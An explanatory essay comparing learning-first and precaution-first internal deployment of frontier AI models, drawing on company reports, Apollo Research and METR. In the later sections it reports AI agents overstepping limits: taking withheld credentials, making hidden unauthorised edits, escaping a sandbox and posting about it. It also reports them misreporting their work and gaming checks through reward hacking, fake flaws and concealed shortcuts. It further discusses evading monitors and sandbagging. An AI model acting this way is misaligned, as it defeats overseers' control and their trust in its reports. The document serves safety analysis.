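# Learning-First and Precaution-First Sequencing in the Internal Deployment of Frontier AI

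## How a new model enters use inside the company that built it

Internal deployment means making an AI model available only within the company that developed it. Frontier AI companies, the few firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models, use their newest models for weeks or months before anyone outside can. A company can let its staff use a model first and base most of the controls on what they observe, or it can require the controls to be in place before giving staff access. The order matters more in 2026, when staff give a new model company code, passwords and hours of work at a stretch, than it did when they only typed questions into a chat window.

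The definition follows *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* drew on the International AI Safety Report, which stated that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Companies have published a good deal since then, but mostly about how heavily they use their models and less about how a model passes from one group of staff to the next.

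### From training to release

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the company adjusts through training until the model produces useful text. Further training makes it behave like an assistant. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots, and run prepared tests, called evaluations, to see what each one can do and how it tends to behave. Companies publish many of the results in a document called a system card. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, training produced several versions, including a "helpful only" one with no safeguards, which the company used in some of the tests under its safety policy.

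Next, a small group tries the model, usually the people who trained it and colleagues whose job is testing. They use it for real tasks and write down what surprises them.

The wider staff get the model next. In chat use, an employee asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, describes employees working this way between 2023 and 2025. They asked early chatbots for short pieces of code and copied them by hand into a text editor, so nothing the model wrote took effect until a person put it somewhere.

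Agentic use removes that pause. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's agent tool Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, explains that the user instead delegates a task of many steps to a system that can inspect files, run commands and change documents by itself. To do this inside a company, the model needs much of the access an employee needs, such as permission to read and change the company's code, and credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program into other systems. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude, the company's family of models, to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, all in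 about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use at OpenAI was "nearly universal" and had largely replaced employees' business use of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, even the company's average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their AI output in Codex. A new model added to an agentic tool like Codex can go into agentic use on the day staff receive it, without a period of ordinary chat first.

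The last internal step, research on the next model, is also the most commercially attractive. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have, so a firm that automates their work can pull further ahead of its rivals. Anthropic has tried automating research on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was recovered between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of that gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents, designing every experiment themselves, recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale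 models.

Staff first come to rely on a model when it is deployed as an agent. They can ignore a chat answer, but they build on the results of a delegated task and stop using the older ways of doing it. One Anthropic employee reported not having personally written any code for about five months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes teams that held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to a main internal help channel also fell. A company in that position can still withdraw a model, but it has less to fall back on.

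Staff can also come to rely on a model well before the public hears of it. Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review, and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. In March, it polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI model, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Most people outside the company still could not use the model after the announcement. Because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic offered it only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

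### The scale of use in 2026

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. By September the share had passed 90%, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. LeMagIT reported the figure in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Volume of code is a crude measure, and Anthropic cautions that its engineers' eightfold rise in code merged per day since 2024 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

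Claude leads a much smaller share of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, and people supervised the work. The 26% figure is consistent with the 90% figure because a model can write nearly all the code for projects that people direct.

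OpenAI measures its internal use of AI in money and tasks. In mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures are based on the list prices an outside customer would pay, so they reflect the amount of use more than OpenAI's costs. Agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour; before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. Two months later, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day, according to OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported bills of up to $23,000 for the heaviest users.

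The same November post estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In September, OpenAI had found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and that agents did very little high-level planning. People at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

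### Dogfooding when the product can act

Software companies have long asked their staff to use unreleased products for everyday work, partly to find faults. They call this dogfooding, from the phrase "eating your own dog food". Suppose a company is about to release a new version of its email program. Testers have checked that every button works, but it takes someone who uses the program all day to discover that search becomes very slow once a mailbox holds ten years of messages. That person tells the colleague who wrote the search function, who fixes it before any customer is affected. The method does little harm because the faults are small, such as a lost draft, and the person affected sees them happen and can report them.

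Much of this carries over to AI models. Anthropic's staff spent weeks trying Mythos Preview and passing on outputs they found striking. Internal use also exposed problems in the company's safety processes that testing the model alone would probably not have found. But while an email program that fails usually just stops working, an agent that fails may keep going with an engineer's permissions and delete the wrong files on a system that several other teams share, perhaps while the engineer who started the task is asleep. The company often trains and monitors its models on that same system, so a serious enough fault can damage the tools for finding faults. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before giving it to staff because it wanted assurance that the model would not cause this sort of damage when working with internal infrastructure.

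### What staff have that the public does not

Staff often start with a snapshot earlier than the final one. Anthropic's employees received an early version of Mythos Preview in February, but the evaluations in the system card cover the final snapshot unless Anthropic notes otherwise. The card therefore mostly describes a later version than the one the company was exposed to in those first weeks. Staff may also work with versions that have fewer safeguards, such as the "helpful only" model.

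Developers also give the model wider privileges internally. An agent inside the company can work on the code, data and training runs used to build the next model, whereas a customer's agent works on the customer's files. Stix and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of internal deployment. They describe "privileged access" to the system, by employees or other AI systems, and its "privileged application" to high-value work such as automating AI research.

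Outsiders see far less of all this. Customers, journalists and academics who are independent of the company soon get to use a public model, while the users of an internal one are mainly employees. Government bodies and other external groups did test Mythos Preview, and Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment. But the company can limit what outside evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a high level of access and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could speed up other AI developers, so readers mostly had to take METR's reasons on trust.

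### The kinds of control

A control is any measure that limits, monitors or stops what a model or its users do. Companies have seven main kinds, and most are similar to measures used in ordinary offices.

Access limits determine who may use the model. A company might, for example, give only its testing team access to a new model for the first week. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on need. Written rules of use cover what those people may do with the model, such as a ban on pasting payroll records into one still under test. Isolation means running the agent in a sealed-off environment, so that any files it deletes are only copies.

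Monitoring is the review of what a model does in real use, by people or by other models. For example, a second model might read an agent's log each night and flag any session in which the agent searched for a password it hadn't been given. Approval of risky actions happens before the action is taken, as when an agent drafts an email to a customer and waits for a person to press "send". Anthropic uses an automated form of approval for code, in which Claude checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. When the company looked back at earlier failures of its claude.ai service, it estimated that this kind of review would have stopped about one in three of the bugs responsible.

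The ability to stop or roll back a model lets an engineer switch it off for everyone and restore the previous version. Weight security protects the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model outside every other control. A company might store the weights so that no single employee can copy them out.

OpenAI took several precautions within three weeks in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training environments, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. It also widened its monitoring and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities led the company to confine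 Astra to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increased use of other models made up about 85% of the drop, as researchers moved their experiments to models that the new restrictions did not cover.

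## The two orders and the argument for each

A company can add any of these controls before or after staff start using a model. OpenAI imposed its July and August 2026 restrictions on models its researchers were already using. It could have held the models back until the restrictions were ready, but it would have lost some weeks of work and known less about what to restrict.

A company follows the learning-first order when it starts using a model internally before writing most of the controls, so that what staff observe can shape those controls. It follows the precaution-first order when specified controls and tests must be in place before internal use begins.

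### Telling the orders apart

Three questions separate them: what must exist before first use, who may use the model and for what, and what evidence permits wider use.

Suppose a company finishes training a coding model on a Friday. If it takes the learning-first approach, its engineers get the model on Monday with the usual logins and logging, and are asked to report anything odd. They may try it on any of their work, since the company learns most from uses nobody planned for. If two weeks pass without serious problems, or the company has fixed the ones it found, the finance team gets the model too.

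If the company works precaution-first, the model is still with the testers on Monday. A document written before training ended lists what has to work, perhaps a sealed-off environment, a tested off switch, and a monitor that catches nine in ten of the rule-breaking sessions the testers stage. Once these work, engineers may use the model for the tasks those controls cover. Giving it access to live customer systems requires another check, with a pass mark set in advance.

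The two orders differ most when the evidence is unclear. Two weeks without a reported problem may mean that the model behaves well or that nobody looked closely. A learning-first company keeps using the model, and anyone who wants to stop has to point to a harm. A precaution-first company keeps use at its current level until someone shows that expanding it is safe.

The two names are descriptive labels, and companies mix the two orders in practice. A company may secure a model's weights from the first day of training but base its rules of use on a month of observation. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommends a similar mixture. It asks developers to forecast a model's abilities before building it and to have security in place when development starts, then to try the model in limited, experimental settings and adapt its deployment to what they learn.

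Some arrangements are hard to classify. A company might record everything its new agent does and have a second model read the logs, but write no rules about what the agent may access. This is learning-first, even if the company refused to start without the monitor, because it is using the monitor to find out which rules it needs. The known weakness of this arrangement is that whoever reads an alert has to decide what counts as wrong while it is happening. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a review of two years of offering models to outside developers, acknowledges that OpenAI took longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy.

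Another company has ten pages of rules but nobody who checks whether staff follow them. It follows neither order, although the rules make it look precaution-first. If the model would have started work on the same day, with the same permissions, without the document, then the rules did not delay or limit its deployment. The company isn't learning much either, because nobody is watching.

A company that tests a model for one day and then opens it to all staff is the hardest to classify as learning-first or precaution-first. Anthropic came close to this with its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, in which specialists ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the alignment chapter of the model's system card. The review was a gate, a check that a model must pass before its use may begin or widen, and it was a precaution-first step if some result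 would have kept the model back. But the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use, so Anthropic was working learning-first on anything that a day of tests could not detect. Whether a test's results can restrict the model's use matters more than how long the test lasts, so a day of testing with a firm pass mark can be stricter than a month of testing whose results nobody has to act on.

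### Public release, the precautionary principle and training pauses

Learning-first resembles iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system to the public, watching how people use it and refining the safeguards. But internal users are colleagues who mostly want the same few things from the model, while a public release brings in strangers with purposes the company would never have thought of.

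The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write several coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released it in stages. The company published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), in February. It published larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

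Between releases, OpenAI worked with four outside research organisations and watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and very little evidence that anyone was acting on it. Holding the model back also became less effective over time, because others could reproduce it and some did. The stages applied only to outsiders; OpenAI itself had all four sizes, and in May it published sample text from each.

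People have since cited GPT-2 in support of opposite views. In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave the GPT-2 release as an example of "outsized caution". The company wrote that such caution made sense if artificial general intelligence, or AGI, were to arrive in one sudden jump. OpenAI now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and expected to learn from each how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at the company, objected that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had shared lessons at every step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

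Each description fits part of what happened. OpenAI held back the larger models until it had evidence, and it got much of that evidence by releasing the smaller ones. Brundage's deeper complaint was about the burden of proof, because he read the 2025 essay as requiring "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone could act on a concern.

Precaution-first requires less than the strictest form of the precautionary principle, under which nobody may introduce a technology until its makers prove it harmless. No set of tests could prove that of an AI model. Precaution-first requires only that certain named checks and controls come before use. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a milder form of the principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A company could accept that and still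 work learning-first if it believed that good monitoring was the cost-effective protection.

Precaution-first is also different from a pause in training. A company can keep training a model that employees are not yet allowed to use, or keep using one that it has stopped training.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in 1980. A technology is easiest to change at the start, when nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre when there were only a few, but its residents had not yet experienced traffic jams. By the time they had, decades later, shops, jobs and whole suburbs depended on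 driving.

On the first day an AI company has a new model, a manager can hold it back simply by not switching it on, but nobody knows how it will behave with real passwords and work. Six weeks later, staff may understand its behavior well, but restricting it could disrupt the experiments they have planned around it. A learning-first company gets this knowledge early but may find the model harder to control later, whereas a precaution-first company keeps control easy but has to decide what to control when it knows less.

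Collingridge's advice does not settle which order is better. Genus and Stirling complain that many writers who cite the dilemma pay little attention to the rest of Collingridge's work, including the several ways it offers to ease the dilemma. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct easily, and used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. On this view, the best technologies are those where people discover mistakes quickly and the mistakes make little difference to the final result. Collingridge also recommended keeping several options open and avoiding decisions that people cannot take in small steps. Competition makes correction harder, because rival firms all try to perfect the same design and stop looking for alternatives.

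For a new AI model, this is a reason to keep the previous one running, so that going back to it takes a day rather than a month. It is also a reason to use a staged rollout, which is possible under either order. The company widens access in steps and decides at each one whether to continue, pause or go back.

### The argument for learning first

Its supporters reason roughly as follows:

1. Prepared tests differ from real use.
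2. Monitored use reveals failures that the tests miss.
3. Early failures are small, and the company can reverse them.
4. The company turns what it learns into controls.
5. Delay has costs.
6. So a company should begin monitored use early and write most of its controls from what it sees.

Many past cases support the claims about testing. When OpenAI opened its model GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it had prepared for political disinformation, among other risks. It limited how much text the model could produce at once, because earlier propaganda campaigns had involved people writing long articles by hand. It later stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

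A pilot study then showed that limiting text length had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The limit had been a sensible precaution against long text, but OpenAI came to suspect that short messages were the greater danger because they could make misleading content look popular. Standard tests had also helped little, because they often did not reflect the misuse the company was seeing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about a model used by OpenAI's own staff.

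The GPT-3 experience carries over only partly to internal use. Most of the surprises came from outside users, and a company's employees are unlikely to use its model to sell fake medicine. Internal use therefore reveals little about public misuse, though it reveals more about how an agent behaves on long, messy engineering jobs. OpenAI also took precautions before it started. It analysed the risks, began with a small private group and capped each customer's usage, so its experience is better evidence for starting small and watching closely than for writing the controls late.

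The claim that early failures are small depends on each model differing only slightly from the last. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from their predecessors. If an agent that could only repair code deleted a file by mistake, the company would learn little from that about a successor that can also break into other computers.

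OpenAI made some allowance for this in its March 2025 essay. The company wrote that if a future model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, it would probably test the model in secure settings and might limit it to trusted users. That is close to precaution-first, so OpenAI's version of learning-first applies only up to some level of danger, and someone has to notice when a model has passed it.

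After observing a failure, someone must also find its cause, write a control and check that it works. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026), accepts iteration as a way of finding an underlying problem, but calls repeatedly patching its symptoms a "time bomb". Suppose an agent gets round a restriction and engineers close that gap. They record fewer incidents for a while, but the agent still tends to look for gaps, and a more capable successor may find one they have missed.

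Delaying a model's deployment means losing research that staff would have done with it, some of it perhaps on safety. A company that holds a model back for two months also learns how it behaves two months later, when it may already be training the next one. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the likelihood and severity of the failures it would prevent. Less is lost where an older model can do the same job. When OpenAI restricted Astra, researchers made up most of the lost computing on other models, although the figures do not show whether those experiments were as useful.

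### The argument for precaution first

The opposing argument has fewer steps:

1. Nobody can undo some of the harms that internal use may cause.
2. Once staff depend on a model, the company finds it hard to withdraw.
3. The insiders who decide have reasons to go ahead.
4. Outsiders bear some of the risk without seeing it or agreeing to it.
5. So specified controls and tests should come before internal use.

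METR set out much of this case in January 2025, when many companies' safety policies concentrated on testing before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a test just before release comes too late to prevent the harm a powerful model can do while only its developer has it. Manufacturers can crash-test a car shortly before selling it because the main danger is to the customer, and a car in the factory endangers hardly anyone. With an AI model, thieves may steal the weights before release, or employees may misuse the model in secret. The model may also be misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against what its developers or users intend. METR worried that such a model could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it.

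METR's recommendations are milder than that list might suggest. It wanted companies to forecast what their models would be able to do, secure the weights before developing more powerful models, monitor internal use better and give whistleblowers much stronger protection. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before "widespread internal usage", which would still let a small group use the model before testing.

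METR also concedes to the other side that a company can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, whereas thieves can steal the weights of a model that nobody is running. But stopping doesn't retrieve anything that has already got out. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, started in 2022 with a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. Closing the service would not have removed the copies other people already had. Stability AI mainly lost time to prepare, because it had meant to publish the weights anyway, but a company that had never meant to publish would lose much more.

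Staff come to depend on a model because it works well. *Claude Mythos Preview system card* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was so reliable that the company used it "quite broadly", often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. On the rare occasions when it failed, some of its actions were "quite concerning". Each decision to give a dependable model more work is reasonable, but after many such decisions the company has a lot of work to take back if it later needs to restrict the model.

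Companies sometimes withdraw a model from internal use, at least for a while, though staff feel the loss. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a model after it misbehaved. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, thought it boded well for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress.

The people who decide whether to wait also benefit from going ahead. Stix and colleagues point out that a company has good commercial reasons to make a product safe for customers, but weaker ones when only its own staff will use the model. Safeguards also often make a model less capable, so a hurried team has a reason to want fewer of them. However, engineers are the first to suffer when an agent deletes their work, so they have good reason to get such faults fixed, though less reason to worry about harm that falls on other people.

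METR objected that companies which develop models in secret put the public at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent". Most legal duties on AI developers begin only when they release a system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

An older ethical argument also supports taking consent seriously. Because nobody can reliably predict what a new technology will do to society, van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, proposed treating its introduction as an experiment and judging it by the principles that govern research on people: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just. The learning-first side can welcome the idea that use is an experiment, but *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* points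 out that people can also stop or leave an experiment. An employee may be able to decline to use a new model, but a hospital whose computers a runaway agent attacks has had no chance to leave, because it didn't know about the experiment.

Precaution-first only partly answers this complaint. A company could run strict gates in complete secrecy, which would make outsiders safer but still give them no say. Disclosure would do more to reduce the secrecy and is compatible with either order. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests, for example, that companies report what share of model-written changes people review and how long models run without human direction.

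### Apollo Research's plan

In April 2025 the Apollo Research report set out a procedure based on the precaution-first case. Stix and colleagues saw two imperfect ways to find out whether a model is dangerous to use internally: testing it first, or "learning the hard lesson when things go wrong". They were especially worried about scheming, in which a model pursues goals of its own and hides them from its developers. A scheming model used for AI research could plant flaws in its successors while appearing to work normally.

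Monitored use is best at revealing failures that the model does not try to hide, which is a serious difficulty for the learning-first argument. But tests have a similar problem. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation so that its developers underestimate its capabilities.

The report made five recommendations:

- Extend each company's safety policy to internal use, with tests for scheming and for whether the company could control the model.
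- Write rules on who may use a model and for what, with different levels of access.
- Set up a team to run the tests and a separate board to supervise internal use.
- Share test results and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.
- Prepare emergency plans with governments.

The team would test the model before internal use, apply restrictions and send its findings to the board. The board, preferably made up of independent experts, would decide whether staff could use the model, and then who could use it and for what. Security researchers might get full access and the sales department little or none. Much of this depends on "tripwires", test results that mean a company must apply safeguards it has already promised. A model that trips none could be used without those extra safeguards. The board would also keep reviewing use and recheck permissions after a near miss,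 so the plan leaves some room for learning.

Stix and colleagues took several of these ideas from industries where American law regulates products before they go on sale. Before testing a new pesticide, its maker needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency and must submit earlier toxicity results. For new chemicals, the rules become stricter as use widens. A manufacturer may make small amounts for research without notifying the agency, but must assess the health risks and warn anyone who may come into contact with the substance. To test-market the chemical, it must show the agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk and state the largest number of people it could expose.

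The chemical rules are a useful precedent for matching the strictness of a check to the scale of use, but what counts as a "small amount" is less clear for an AI model. A chatbot used by ten people is a small deployment by most measures, while a single agent with permission to change the code for the company's next model may not be.

### The premises in dispute

Both sides can accept that tests miss some failures and that waiting has drawbacks. They disagree about whether tests before use catch the failures that matter, and whether the first serious failure will be small enough to learn from. They disagree about whether companies fix the causes of what they observe, and whether they will withdraw a model that their staff rely on. They also disagree about how far to trust insiders to judge the risks and not to misuse or leak what they have access to, and about whether outsiders should have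 a say before use begins or only learn about it afterwards. The answers may differ between models, so a company could, without contradiction, put learning first for a chatbot and precaution first for an agent that can change its own monitoring system.

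## Whether testing before use finds the failures that matter

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 is useful evidence because the company later published what its tests had found and what they had missed. It also published rough failure rates from the following weeks of use, so we can estimate how much testing would have been enough.

### The 24-hour check

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Staff could therefore use an early snapshot immediately in agentic tools such as Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Some of these tools offered "auto mode", in which the agent works with few interruptions and automated filters block actions that look unsafe.

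Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic worried a misaligned model could act against the company from inside its systems. Anthropic kept the first usable version out of agentic tools for 24 hours and gave it only to a small testing group. During that time, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

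Some of these tested how the model tended to behave. In an automated behavioural audit, one AI model puts the model under test into invented situations, often by playing the user, and another scores the tested model's behaviour. The team ran a large audit of this kind, plus a version in which they altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to think about being tested. They also reviewed what it had recently done in reinforcement learning, and monitored its responses to a week of real prompts that staff had sent to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, on which many other protections depend.

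Other assessments measured what a misaligned model could do without being caught or stopped. The team tested how well the model could evade safeguards and whether it was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also measured how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning, because people who monitor a model rely heavily on its written reasoning.

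The team found no evidence that the model had consistent misaligned goals. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one test with malicious hidden instructions, it told the user about them instead of following them. Based on these findings, the team recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

Some results were less reassuring. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor flagging it. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, so harmful planning might not show in its text. It sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had skipped, and on hard mathematics it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Testers could still detect this, but the model's general competence made it harder.

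The check revealed that the model was dishonest about its own work, though not in pursuit of some larger aim. Anthropic went ahead because it had designed the check to make a "coarse go/no-go" decision about the most acute risks. In its account, the company mentions no pass mark set in advance, so it is hard to say how much worse the results would have had to be for it to hold the model back.

### What monitored use revealed

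Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with versions earlier than the final one. The model was usually trying to finish a task that somebody had given it:

- A researcher asked it to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. It shut down every similar evaluation that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.
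- It was preparing some code-related material for an employee and published it on a public web page, which the employee had not intended.
- In several cases it obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and for the system that stores the company's code.
- It came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method. It then worked out an answer of its own and took care that this was not suspiciously accurate.
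- It edited files that it had no permission to edit, and kept the edits out of the change history.

Another of the severe incidents happened in a test. Staff already had access to the model version involved when a simulated user told it to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites. It did not reach its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems. Not all the discoveries came from use, since a test revealed this behaviour, though only after the 24 hours were over.

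Most of the published rates come from an automated system that reviews logs afterwards. It found attempts to get round a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 completions (single responses from the model), and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000. In some of the dishonest cases, staff had asked the model to look for security flaws in a piece of software, and it inserted flaws itself and then reported them as if they had already been there. It inserted them only in sealed-off copies of the software.

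These rates count only what the reviewing system detected. It found no long-running strategic deception, but that is the behaviour a model would be most likely to hide.

Anthropic admitted that when it first gave staff these versions, it was "not aware of the level of risk" they posed. It eventually judged the risk manageable, but said this kind of surprise "sets a concerning precedent". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors created significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but considered the standard of rigour too low for more capable models.

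### Why the check missed them

In a later review, Anthropic gave three reasons why the check had not tested the model hard enough in long agentic sessions. First, the auditing model had trouble simulating very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were so rare that the team would have needed a great many sessions to see one. Second, only a small group had access to the model, so it was used for fewer kinds of work than it later would be across the company. Third, the testers had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

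More time and preparation would allow longer, less rushed test sessions. Anthropic plans to rehearse its tests on an even earlier snapshot and to run more of them inside the tools that staff use. The small number of testers is harder to fix. Twenty security specialists could test a model for a month and never ask it to tidy up a shared folder that the finance team had used for years. Adding people to the group makes the test more realistic but exposes more of the company to the model before testing is finished.

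The system card also reports that every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked less risky than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model, on every assessment of the model's tendencies alone. But Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice yet may put clients in greater danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

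Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, and staff respond by giving it ten times as many unsupervised tasks. There would then be five times as many unsupervised failures. A behavioural test before deployment would correctly show an improvement, but the increase in failures would still surprise the company. To predict the number of failures, the company would also have to forecast how staff will use the model, which depends partly on how good they find it.

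Anthropic did have some warning from training. It reviewed several hundred thousand records from across training and found that the model had tried to get past network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and had succeeded in about 0.01%. The model did this to download data that let it take a shortcut on its task, and it used the same technique as in its escape from the sealed-off computer. Anthropic says that the behaviour raised some concern, but that it was unclear how it would carry over to real work. This part of the miss was therefore a failure to interpret the evidence, which more tests would not necessarily have corrected.

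A different fault from the same period shows that a company can sometimes catch a problem in training and undo it with little lost work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without properly doing the task. Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier snapshot. These habits were plainly visible in the model's writing, so they were far easier to find than a behavior that occurs once in many thousands of sessions.

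### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a particular way in a fraction p of its sessions, and that the sessions are independent. The chance that n sessions all pass without the failure is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability p per session, a tester needs about 3/p sessions. The chance of missing the failure in all n sessions is (1 − p)^n, which has to fall to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost equal to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn has to be about 3. A failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions therefore takes about 30,000 sessions to find, and one that happens once in a million takes about three million.

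The table applies the same rule to some of the rates Anthropic published for Mythos Preview. An interaction is an exchange with the model, and a transcript is the record of a session. All the rates are upper limits, so the numbers needed are minimums.

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round a restriction to finish a task | below 1 in 10,000 completions | more than 30,000 completions |
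| Breaking a rule and then trying to hide it | below 1 in 100,000 interactions | more than 300,000 interactions |
| Putting confidential material where outsiders could reach it | below 1 in 500,000 completions | more than 1.5 million completions |
| Clear cover-ups in Claude Code | below 1 in 1,000,000 transcripts | more than 3 million transcripts |

If 50 people run 20 sessions each in a one-day test, their 1,000 sessions give them about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, and a 0.1% chance of seeing one that occurs once in a million. If they test every day for two weeks, the chances rise to about 75% and 1.4%. If 2,000 employees use the model at the same rate, they run 40,000 sessions a day and will almost certainly see the more common failure on the first day. After six working weeks, they have about a 70% chance of having seen the rarer one.

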